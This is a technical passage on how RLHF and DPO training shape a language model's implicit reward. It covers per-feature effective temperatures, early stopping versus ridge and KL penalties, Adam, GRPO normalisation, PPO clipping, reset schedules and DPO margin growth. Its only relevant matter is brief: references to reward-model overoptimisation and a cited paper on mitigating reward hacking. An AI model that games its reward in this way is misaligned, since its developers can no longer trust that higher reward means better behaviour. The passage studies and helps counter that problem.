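A tabular model has a separate score for each response. If a language model worked that way, the log-ratios of almost all long responses would carry no information about their individual rewards, because each one is so improbable that its score would hardly change. In practice, responses share parameters, so an update to one changes the probabilities of many others, and rare responses can gain or lose probability without ever being sampled.

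The feature-based policies described earlier give a simple model of this sharing. If f_i(x,y) is the i-th feature of a response and d_i is the change in its weight since the start of fine-tuning, then

log-ratio = Σ_i d_i f_i(x,y) + a constant for the prompt.

This is a reasonable approximation for a neural network whose parameters move only slightly, where each f_i measures how the log-probability responds to one parameter. If the reward is a sum of the same features with weights w_i, the regularised optimum divides every weight by β, giving d_i = w_i/β.

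An ordinary gradient run approaches this optimum at a different speed for each feature. The slope of expected reward with respect to d_i is the covariance between feature i and the reward. The slope of the KL divergence is the covariance between feature i and the log-ratio. If the features are uncorrelated under the policy and feature i has variance v_i, these slopes are v_i w_i and v_i d_i. With small steps, the weight therefore changes at the rate

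v_i (w_i − β d_i)

per unit of cumulative step size. A feature that hardly varies among the model's responses gives the gradient little to work with, however much reward it carries. Huang and colleagues give the general form of this gradient, in which the covariance matrix of the features multiplies the distance to the optimum. A natural gradient step cancels that matrix, which is why it stays on the ideal path.

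If the variances keep their values under the reference model, the equation has the solution

d_i = (w_i/β) × (1 − exp(−β v_i S)),

where S is the cumulative step size. Each feature then has its own effective temperature,

β / (1 − exp(−β v_i S)).

This has the same form as the single effective temperature for mirror descent with small steps, but with v_i S in place of S, so each feature has in effect had a different length of training.

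Suppose β = 0.1 and two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The second could be a yes-or-no property that about one response in a hundred has, such as containing a correct citation.

| Cumulative step size | Effective temperature, variance 1 | Effective temperature, variance 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.386 | 33.4 | 87 |
| 30 | 0.105 | 3.38 | 32 |
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.386 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 1.05 |

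At S = 30, the implicit reward has 95 per cent of the common feature's true weight and 3 per cent of the rare feature's. Suppose that each feature has a true weight of 0.1, and that response A is half a standard deviation above response B on the common feature, but only B has the rare feature. The true reward is higher for B (0.10 against 0.05). The implicit reward is higher for A (0.048 against 0.003), and no choice of β corrects this.

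Expected reward and KL again barely reveal the problem. By S = 30 this run has a KL of about 0.45 nats, nearly all of it from the common feature. The best policy with the same KL would gain only half a per cent more reward, because the rare feature appears in too few responses to affect the average much. The implicit reward can still be badly wrong for individual responses that have the rare feature.

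With a KL penalty, the distortion disappears only as the run converges. The common feature comes within 1 per cent of the nominal β at S = 46, and the rare one does so at about S = 4,600. The logged KL may therefore level off when only the high-variance features have converged. Without a penalty, the effective temperature of feature i is 1/(v_i S), and the ratio between the two features' temperatures stays at 100 while the variances stay fixed.

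Treating the variances as constant is exact for normally distributed features, because multiplying the probabilities by the exponential of a feature shifts its mean without changing its variance. For other features, it holds only while the policy is near the reference. For example, if training makes a rare property common, the property's variance rises from about 0.01 towards 0.25 and the policy begins to learn it faster. The variance falls again if nearly every response comes to have the property.

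When features are correlated, the formula applies to their uncorrelated combinations, not to each feature separately, so a single feature may mix several temperatures. The relevant variance is between responses to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. A property that is common in responses to one prompt in a hundred and absent from the rest therefore also has low variance, and the model learns it slowly.

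The softmax table is the special case with one feature per response, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), where p is the response's probability, so the features for rare responses have low variance.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

Statisticians studied the same uneven convergence in linear regression long before RLHF. Ridge regression, the usual method with an explicit penalty, adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the squared error. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare it with gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early. They trace early stopping back to at least 1974 in applied mathematics and 1989 in neural networks.

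Both methods shrink the ordinary least-squares solution, and both shrink it most in directions where the data vary least. In a direction with variance v, ridge regression keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the fitted value. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps

1 − exp(−vS).

No rule for choosing λ from S makes these fractions equal in every direction, but λ = 1/S brings them close. At S = 10 and λ = 0.1, the fraction for a direction with variance 1 is 99.995 per cent under early stopping and 91 per cent under ridge. For a direction with variance 0.01, the fractions are 9.5 and 9.1 per cent. Ali and colleagues also show that early stopping exactly solves a penalised problem in which the penalty can differ between directions. The penalty strength in a direction with variance v is v/(exp(vS) − 1), which is almost zero for the first direction and 0.095 for the second.

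Early stopping and ridge regression give similar errors. Ali and colleagues measure risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, and prove that early stopping has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/S. In each direction, early stopping's error from shrinking the true signal is no larger than ridge's. The fraction it keeps is at most 1.30 times ridge's, so its error from noise is at most 1.30², or 1.69, times as large. If both methods use their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction, the average risk of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the best average risks differed by less than half a per cent.

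This result supports early stopping as a substitute for a penalty on weights. It does not support early stopping as a substitute for a KL penalty, which measures changes in the model's outputs. In the feature model above, with fixed variances, the penalties on a set of weight changes d_i are

- ridge: (λ/2) Σ d_i²
- KL: (β/2) Σ v_i d_i²

The reward gained from moving weight i is v_i w_i d_i. Under the KL penalty, v_i appears in both the reward and the penalty, so it cancels and the optimum is d_i = w_i/β for every feature. Under the ridge penalty, v_i appears only in the reward, so the optimum is d_i = v_i w_i/λ. A large change to a low-variance feature adds little KL because it alters few responses, but the ridge penalty for a change of a given size is the same whatever the feature's variance.

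An unpenalised gradient run in this model stops at d_i = S v_i w_i, which is exactly the ridge solution with λ = 1/S. This matches a KL-penalised optimum only if all the features that carry reward have the same variance. Early stopping with ordinary gradients therefore limits how far the weights move and spreads the implied KL budget unevenly over the features.

A run with a KL penalty that is stopped early behaves approximately like a converged run with both the KL penalty and a ridge penalty on the change in weights. In the stopped run, feature i reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−β v_i S) of its KL optimum, which is the regression formula with β v_i in place of v. By the same inequality, this is between 1 and 1.30 times the fraction reached by a converged run with a KL coefficient of β and a ridge penalty of 1/S. At S = 30 and β = 0.1, the stopped run reaches 95 per cent for the feature with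 variance 1 and 3.0 per cent for the feature with variance 0.01, while the converged run with both penalties reaches 75 and 2.9 per cent.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) covers gradient descent on a ridge-penalised regression loss, stopped after a set number of steps, with any learning-rate schedule. A ridge penalty of λ raises the convergence rate in a direction with variance v from v to v + λ, so even the flattest directions converge at a rate of at least λ. Under a KL penalty, the rate is β v_i, which is close to zero for a feature that hardly varies. Raising β speeds up convergence but also moves the optimum closer to the reference model.

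## What counts as training length under PPO, GRPO and Adam

The theory so far measures training length by cumulative step size and assumes that doubling the reward moves the policy twice as far per step. That assumption fails in language-model training, because the optimiser and the reinforcement-learning algorithm both rescale the gradient before it changes the weights.

### Adam and the scale of the reward

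Most developers use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m₁, and another of the squared gradient, m₂. It changes the parameter by

learning rate × m₁ / (√m₂ + a tiny constant).

If every gradient is ten times as large, m₁ and √m₂ both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. An unpenalised run on rewards of 0, 10 and 20 therefore follows almost the same path as a run on rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Mirror descent would move the log-ratios ten times as far per step. After 500 steps of Adam the two models have nearly the same log-probabilities, so nobody can tell from them which rewards the developer used. (In DPO, β also multiplies the gradient, and early in training Adam largely cancels that factor too.)

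Gao, Schulman and Hilton rescaled the scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* only after their experiments finished. They judged that this probably made no difference to the reinforcement-learning runs because of Adam's scale invariance, though algorithmic details might cause slight differences. One such detail is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed threshold before Adam averages it. If two runs differ only in the scale of their rewards, clipping might shorten every gradient in the run with larger rewards and none in the other.

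Adam also changes how fast features move relative to one another. In the feature model of the previous section, the average gradient for feature i is v_i w_i. A batch of B responses estimates it with noise of about σ_r √(v_i/B), where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward. If the noise is much larger than the average, it determines √m₂, and each step moves the weight by about

η √(B v_i) w_i / σ_r.

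The speed now depends on √v_i instead of v_i. Without a penalty, the effective temperatures of features with variances of 1 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 10, compared with 100 under ordinary gradient steps. Batch size also becomes part of training length, since quadrupling it doubles the movement per step. If the noise is small instead, m₁/√m₂ is close to 1 or −1 and every weight moves at the same speed, regardless of how much reward its feature carries.

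The learning-rate schedule can also make step count and cumulative step size differ. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a run with a nominal β of 0.01 and a learning rate that follows a cosine curve from 5 × 10⁻⁷ down to 5 × 10⁻⁸ over 300 steps. Training stops at step 200, after two-thirds of the scheduled steps but about 89 per cent of the scheduled cumulative step size.

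### Normalised advantages and the KL penalty

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward even without Adam. In the exact case of mirror descent, the log-ratio becomes the reward times the sum of η/σ_t, where σ_t is the standard deviation at step t. Steps therefore count for more when rewards vary less. In the three-answer example, σ is 0.59 under the reference model, so a first step of 0.1 counts as 0.17.

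With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters again because the optimum depends on r/β. Multiplying both the reward and β by ten only multiplies the gradient by ten, which Adam cancels. Under Adam, multiplying the reward alone by ten is therefore equivalent to keeping the reward and dividing β by ten. In the three-answer example with β = 1, this moves the optimum from a KL of 0.227 nats to about 3.00 nats. Runs with the original and scaled rewards are still hard to tell apart at first, when the penalty has little effect.

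This argument depends on where the algorithm normalises. If it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then normalises the result, both terms are divided by the same number, so r/β is unchanged. If it normalises only the reward and adds the penalty to the loss separately, multiplying the reward by ten has no effect, and β is in effect measured in standard deviations of the reward.

### One temperature per prompt in GRPO

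Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, uses the second arrangement. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The reward is often 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If the model passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it first multiplies a unit of reward by 2 at p = 0.5, by 3.3 at p = 0.1 and by 10 at p = 0.01.

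The division cancels any factor that all responses to a prompt share, so doubling the reward on hard prompts has no effect. For this reason, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies its proposed prompt-dependent weights for pass/fail rewards after the division.

In mirror descent with small steps, the multipliers give each prompt its own effective temperature, which changes as the prompt's success rate changes. The next table assumes large groups and no KL penalty.

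| Success rate at the start | First multiplier | Effective temperature at S = 0.1 | At S = 0.5 | At S = 1 | Success rate at S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.99 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.19 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Without the division, all three prompts would share the same effective temperatures of 10, 2 and 1. With it, someone who applied a single multiplier at S = 0.1 would conclude that passing is worth four times as much on the hardest prompt as on the easiest, although the true difference between passing and failing is 1 on both. By S = 1, the hardest prompt's multiplier has fallen from 10 to 2.1 and the easiest prompt's has risen from 2 to 3.7. This happens because the multiplier is smallest at a success rate of 0.5 and grows towards either extreme.

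Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how prompts share the KL budget. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that the leading term of the KL between the starting policy and the regularised optimum is p(1 − p)/(2β²) for raw pass/fail rewards but 1/(2β²) for standardised ones. The first is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, while the second is the same for every prompt. On the ideal path, a short GRPO run therefore resembles training with an equal KL limit on each prompt rather than a single β.

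Groups are small in practice, which weakens the effect on hard prompts. With eight responses, the standard deviation is either zero or at least √7/8, so the multiplier cannot exceed 3.02. At p = 0.01, 92 per cent of these groups contain no pass and give no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the average update exactly for any group size. Groups of eight achieve 93 per cent of the large-group update at p = 0.5 and 54 per cent at p = 0.05, and the paper's formula gives about 26 per cent at p = 0.01. The paper estimates that 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no update on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Two prompts that appear equally often in training can therefore receive very different numbers of updates.

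Ordinary gradients reverse which prompts move faster. In a model where each prompt has one score that sets its log-odds of passing, the plain gradient is p(1 − p), and GRPO's division by the reward's standard deviation changes it to √(p(1 − p)). With the division, a prompt at p = 0.01 moves about one-fifth as fast as one at p = 0.5, compared with about one twenty-fifth without it. GRPO therefore narrows a gap that ordinary gradients create, although it creates a gap on the mirror-descent path. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 such prompts, GRPO raised success on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled on them.

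Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as an adaptive step size, because the objective curves less on prompts whose rewards vary less and so allows larger steps. In their experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than using a single divisor for all prompts. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when the prompts' variances differed more. At 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically clear difference.

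Other algorithms use other multipliers, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares more than twenty. MaxRL, for example, divides by the success rate itself, so its multipliers at the three success rates are 2, 10 and 100. The paper notes that the overall size of the gradient implicitly rescales the learning rate. Adam largely cancels a change in that size, but it cannot cancel differences between prompts in the same batch.

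A KL penalty does not make the temperatures equal. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, solves the penalised GRPO problem exactly and finds a gap between the log-ratios of passing and failing responses of

1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The effective temperature is therefore about β√(p(1 − p)). Since p is the success rate of the policy that generated the latest samples, the target moves whenever the policy improves. Take β = 1 and a prompt that the reference model passes one time in ten. Successive exact solutions have temperatures of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.50, and the success rate settles at about 0.45. A prompt that starts at 0.5 never settles at an intermediate rate. Its success rate climbs towards 1, the standard deviation shrinks, and the multiplier grows until ε limits it. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the temperature ends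 near 0.003, so the same nominal β leads to temperatures that differ by a factor of more than 150.

### Clipping and the distance from the previous policy

PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch of sampled responses. For each token, they compute the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping has no effect until later steps. Clipping also doesn't limit the size of any single step. Hsu and colleagues show that one large update can move a policy far past the threshold, and clipping then only keeps it from moving further on that batch.

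If no update overshoots, clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow in each batch. At a threshold of 0.2, each batch can multiply the probability by at most 1.2, so a token at 0.01 needs at least 22 batches to reach 0.5. At a threshold of 0.28, it needs at least 16. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper threshold to 0.28 because the limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. At 0.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because clipping would apply only above 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1.

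Clipping can also distort the implicit reward. When two responses both reach the clipping limit, their log-ratios have risen by the same amount, even if one earned twice the reward. Hsu and colleagues built a task with 100 actions, where half earn nothing, one earns 1 on average and the rest earn about 0.5. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of its runs. When a batch missed the best action, the update raised the probabilities of the mediocre ones to the clipping limit, which made the best action harder to sample. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, clipping still failed in 15 per cent of runs, while a KL penalty towards the previous policy succeeded in all 20.

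That penalty also limits the speed of training, and the total distance depends on the number of rounds. If each round moves the policy 0.0001 nats from the previous one, the KL from the starting model after 100 rounds in a constant direction is about 1 nat, because KL grows with the square of distance. If the directions are random, it is about 0.01 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy makes the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

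### Controllers and KL thresholds

An adaptive KL controller changes β during the run. In the exact case, every step still adds a multiple of the reward to the log-ratio, so changing β affects only the log-ratio's scale. The final β equals the effective temperature only if the run has settled at the target KL. The controller that Lambert describes changes β by at most 2 per cent per update. If the KL stays far below its target for the first 100 updates, β falls to 13 per cent of its starting value and takes about another 100 updates to recover. The policy may overshoot the target during the recovery, and if the run stops at that point, the final β doesn't indicate either its effective temperature or its KL budget.

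When training stops at a KL threshold, the number of steps varies. In the exact case without a penalty, two runs with different learning rates cross the threshold after different numbers of steps but at nearly the same policy, provided their steps are small. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 also lead to the same stopped policy as rewards of 0, 10 and 20. A threshold therefore makes KL budgets comparable across optimisers, but the absolute size of the reward still can't be recovered from the log-ratio.

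### Recent training recipes

Several training reports from 2025 show how little of this control the nominal β now provides.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model | Peak learning rate | Clipping thresholds (down, up) | Gradient steps per batch of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | none | none | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2, 0.28 | 16 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | reset when validation scores stall or fall | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2, 0.4 | 4 |
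| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | 0.001 | replaced every 400 steps | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10, 10 | 16 |

*DAPO* drops the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. The trained model reached 50 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with half the training steps of the DeepSeek run used for comparison. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would.

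*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a clipping threshold of 10, so a token's probability can grow elevenfold before clipping applies. The lower bound of −9 has no effect, because a probability ratio cannot be negative. The KL coefficient of 0.001 also hardly restrains the policy. By Mroueh's formula, a prompt with a pass rate of p = 0.5 would have a gap of about 2,000 nats between the log-ratios of passing and failing responses at the regularised optimum. A 400-step stage could not plausibly reach that gap, so the number of steps determines how far the policy moves between resets.

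*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training in the style of ProRL, uses a coefficient ten times smaller and yet finds that the KL term can come to dominate the loss. Its KL estimator may be part of the reason. For each sampled token the estimator computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

which grows exponentially when a token becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. A token whose log-ratio is −10 contributes about 22,000, or 2.2 after multiplication by β, which is larger than a typical standardised advantage. Such tokens are rare, but a batch contains millions of tokens. The developers responded by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimiser's running averages. They split training into eight successive runs, with interventions such as longer responses and new data between them, and used about 16,000 GPU-hours in all.

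After a reset, the penalty measures KL from the new reference, so the logged value starts again from zero. The whole KL budget has to be measured against the original model. If each stage converged, the total could be calculated from the reciprocals of the stages' coefficients, but with coefficients this small the stages do not converge. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resets the reference at regular intervals purely to slow training down and avoid any single large drift. It rewards shorter reasoning, which can make a model stop thinking too early if the policy changes quickly.

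The length of a stage matters as well as the number of resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that longer stages give a better trade-off between KL and the reward used as ground truth. It attributes the advantage of resets over a falling β to the fact that a reset keeps the policy near the last stage's policy, where the reward model was still reliable, whereas a falling β still penalizes distance from the original reference.

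Developers of tool-using agents have mostly stopped using the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it so that reward would improve faster. His own team, TMax, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so it chose β = 0. The instability in TMax's runs grew on tasks with more than ten turns and was absent on tasks with fewer than five. The team traced it to differences between the policy being trained and the slightly older copy that generates the samples. The GLM-5 and Kimi teams now discard the gradients of tokens on which those two policies differ too much. This limits how stale the training data can be, but the distance from the original model still depends on how long the run lasts.

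## How the implicit reward grows during DPO training

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the model, so it doesn't use clipping or group statistics. The coefficient β in its loss, −log σ(βΔ), affects both how fast the preference margin Δ grows and the value at which it would converge. In a run that stops early, the effect on speed can matter more.

### One preference pair

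Suppose that many raters compare the same two responses, and that a share p of them prefer the first. Write u = βΔ for the implicit reward gap between the responses. The average loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u),

and its slope with respect to Δ is −β(p − σ(u)). Let g be the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the model's weights, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights can move the margin. A gradient step of size η then raises Δ by about ηβg²(p − σ(u)). Since u is β times Δ, small steps give

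du/dt = k(p − σ(u)), with k = ηβ²g²,

where t is the number of steps. Here σ(u) is the share of raters that the implicit reward predicts will choose the first response, and u rises as long as this prediction is below the actual share. If the learning rate varies, kt becomes β²g²S, where S is the cumulative step size. The equation treats g as constant, which is reasonable only while the weights have moved little.

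If the raters always agree, p = 1 and the solution is

u + e^u = 1 + kt.

The implicit gap is therefore about 2.18 at kt = 10, 4.57 at kt = 100 and 6.90 at kt = 1,000. Once u is large, each tenfold increase in kt adds about 2.3 to the gap. Growth slows but never stops, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

When the labels are unanimous, the size of the implicit reward gap between two responses depends on when training stopped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 2.18, 4.57 and 6.90 mean that raters choose the first response in 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of comparisons, even though the labels were unanimous in all three cases. The true gap is infinite, so no effective temperature could correct the implicit gap.

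Azar and colleagues identified the underlying problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). If raters always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair. They added that this is common in small datasets even when raters would sometimes disagree. For example, if 75 per cent of raters prefer a response, five raters will all choose it about 24 per cent of the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous when considered alone.

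Stopping early keeps the margin finite, but the policy may still have moved far from the reference model. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 2.18 corresponds to a Δ of 21.8, so training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about three billion.

### How conflicting labels compress large gaps

When raters disagree, the margin has a finite optimum at u = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the true reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. It is 1.10 for p = 0.75 and 4.60 for p = 0.99, a ratio of 4.2. Early in training, however, σ(u) is still close to ½ and

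u ≈ kt(p − ½).

The initial growth rates of the two gaps are therefore in the ratio 0.49 to 0.25, or about 2.0. The table shows how the gap grows for both pairs and for a unanimous pair, all at the same k.

| kt | Implicit gap, p = 0.75 | Implicit gap, p = 0.99 | Implicit gap, p = 1 | Ratio of the p = 0.99 gap to the p = 0.75 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.0 |
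| 10 | 0.96 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 4.11 | 4.57 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 4.60 | 6.90 | 4.2 |

Early stopping thus distorts the gaps by compressing large ones more than small ones. At kt = 1, the implicit gap must be multiplied by 5.0 for the first pair and 10.6 for the second. The pairs stay in the correct order throughout, provided they share the same k, but near-unanimity and full unanimity are almost indistinguishable until kt is well above 10.

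The compression is mild for weak preferences. When the true gap r is small, σ(r) − ½ is close to r/4, so the implicit gap is about kt/4 times the true gap, and the error is almost entirely a constant scale factor. The initial growth is 8 per cent below this proportional rule at a true gap of 1 and 57 per cent below it at a true gap of 4.60.

Strong preferences also take longer to converge. Near the optimum, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate of kp(1 − p), which is 19 times slower for p = 0.99 than for p = 0.75. A run can therefore finish learning the contested pairs while the nearly unanimous ones are still far from their true gaps.

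Azar and colleagues proposed the IPO loss, which penalises the squared distance between Δ and a target of 1/(2β). When labels conflict, the average loss is smallest at Δ = (p − ½)/β. An early-stopped DPO run therefore has nearly the same log-ratio gaps as a converged IPO run whose coefficient is 1/(βg²S). In both, the gap measures how far the win rate is above one half, rather than the log-odds that the Bradley–Terry model requires.

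The compression comes from fitting probabilities instead of rewards. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, sort training methods by what they fit: a target policy, a reward, a reward difference or a preference probability. DPO fits the last of these. A method that had numerical rewards and minimised (u − r)² would instead follow

u = r(1 − exp(−2kt)).

Every pair with the same k would then have reached the same fraction of its true gap, so one multiplier would correct them all. DPO needs only choices between responses, but a choice doesn't show how much better one response is than the other.

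Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a more optimistic result on convergence. They analyse policies that score responses with fixed features and a weight vector of limited length. For gradient descent on n comparisons, the part of their error bound due to unfinished optimisation is of order

(1/β)(1 − β/n)^t.

The gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially, although slowly when β is small. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, each 63 per cent reduction takes about 100,000 steps, ignoring constants. Without the limit on the weights, a unanimous pair has no finite optimum, and its loss falls only in proportion to 1/(kt).

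### What happens when β changes and the learning rate does not

In the usual interpretation, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. At a fixed learning rate, it also shrinks each gradient step. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the combined effect and found that the distance the model moves first rises and then falls as β increases.

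The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HelpSteer3, which has about 36,300 training comparisons after ties are removed. It used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a batch size of 24 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, for six epochs or 9,078 steps. It used five random seeds for each of four values of β. The final KL was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. If β had acted only as a KL coefficient, the smallest β would have produced the largest KL.

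A denser sweep covered 14 values of β with one to five seeds each. The next table shows results for nine of these values, measured on 1,920 held-out pairs at the epoch with the best held-out preference score. The fourth column is the average implicit reward gap, β times the average Δ. The last column is the Δ that the equation for a unanimous pair predicts from the run's cumulative step size of 0.91 and Kruzhilov's initial estimate of about 250 for g.

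| β | KL per token | Average Δ | β × average Δ | Predicted Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28.1 | 0.028 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 | 0.24 | 55 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 | 68 |
| 0.005 | 0.842 | 120 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 162 |
| 0.02 | 0.290 | 45.4 | 0.91 | 151 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 21.9 | 1.6 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 28 |

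The fourth column is the most informative for inferring a reward. All the runs used the same comparisons, and a converged gap depends only on how often raters chose each response. The column would therefore be constant if every run had converged to the ideal optimum. Instead, it rises more than 400-fold, so multiplying log-ratios by the nominal β gives very different rewards for the same data.

Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall with a stopping tolerance, τ. The model assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when the slope of the loss, βσ(−βΔ), falls below τ. This gives a final margin of

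Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

When β is below 2τ, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the slope is too small from the start. The margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. The observed peak, between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, implies τ ≈ 0.0006, and a fit to the shape of the whole curve gives nearly the same value. Kruzhilov notes that both estimates use the same sweep, so their agreement checks consistency but is not an independent test. The fit also needs a free vertical scale, because the average measured margin is only about 35 per cent of the predicted one.

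A limited number of steps can produce a similar curve without any tolerance. For a unanimous pair at a fixed cumulative step size S, Δ is zero at β = 0, rises with β to a peak where β²g²S ≈ 8.4, and then falls. The implicit gap u at the peak is exactly 2. When β is small, Δ is about ½βg²S, and the margin is small because the run is slow. When β is large, the loss flattens after only a small change in the model's probabilities.

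This equation reproduces the margins at the two smallest values of β well, but it puts the peak at β = 0.012, about four times too high. This may be partly because g grows during training. Kruzhilov's estimates of g rise from about 250 to between 360 and 370 by the end of the first epoch, which would speed up training and move the peak to a lower β. At higher β the equation predicts margins that are two to four times too large, perhaps because similar training pairs have conflicting labels and the measured margins come from held-out pairs. The estimate of g comes from the average gradient of a batch, in which pairs partly cancel one another, so close agreement in any row may be partly luck.

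The two explanations predict different results for longer runs. If the tolerance is fixed, a run in the dead zone would stay near the reference model however long it lasted. If the number of steps is the limit, a longer run would keep moving, and the β at the peak would fall in proportion to 1/√S. Kruzhilov's tolerance combines gradient noise, learning-rate decay and run length, so the sweep cannot separate their effects. The run at β = 0.0005 did move a little, with an average margin of 16, and Kruzhilov accepts that the dead zone is not absolute.

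### Equal losses and unequal KL

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model's log-ratios have moved twice as far. The loss curve therefore cannot show how much KL budget a run has used unless the runs being compared have the same β.

Kruzhilov tested this by pairing SGD runs that had the same product of β and learning rate. The next table shows the four comparisons. The UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B had four seeds per setting, and the others had one. Each loss difference is the largest between the paired runs from the first epoch onwards, and each KL ratio is the KL of the run with the smaller β divided by that of the other run.

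| Dataset and model | First run: β, learning rate | Second run: β, learning rate | Largest difference in validation loss | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01, 0.001 | 0.02, 0.0005 | 0.005 | 2.9–4.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05, 0.0002 | 0.1, 0.0001 | 0.003 | about 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01, 0.0003 | 0.03, 0.0001 | 0.008 | 6.2–8.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005, 0.003 | 0.015, 0.001 | 0.030 | 1.8–3.1 |

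In the first comparison, the final validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, while the KL was 0.81 nats per token in one run and 0.28 in the other. The two models also had clearly different win rates against a common baseline.

Kruzhilov argues that matching the product ηβ makes the implicit gaps of the two runs follow similar paths late in training. The scalar equation supports this only in part. Equal ηβ gives the two runs the same initial speed in Δ, but the speed of u is ηβ²g², so u grows twice as fast in the run with twice the β. For a unanimous pair, the run with the larger β would stay ahead. When the slower run reaches kt = 10, with an implicit gap of 2.18 and a loss of 0.107, the faster one is at kt = 20, with a gap of 2.90 and a loss of 0.054. The losses would continue to differ by a factor of about two.

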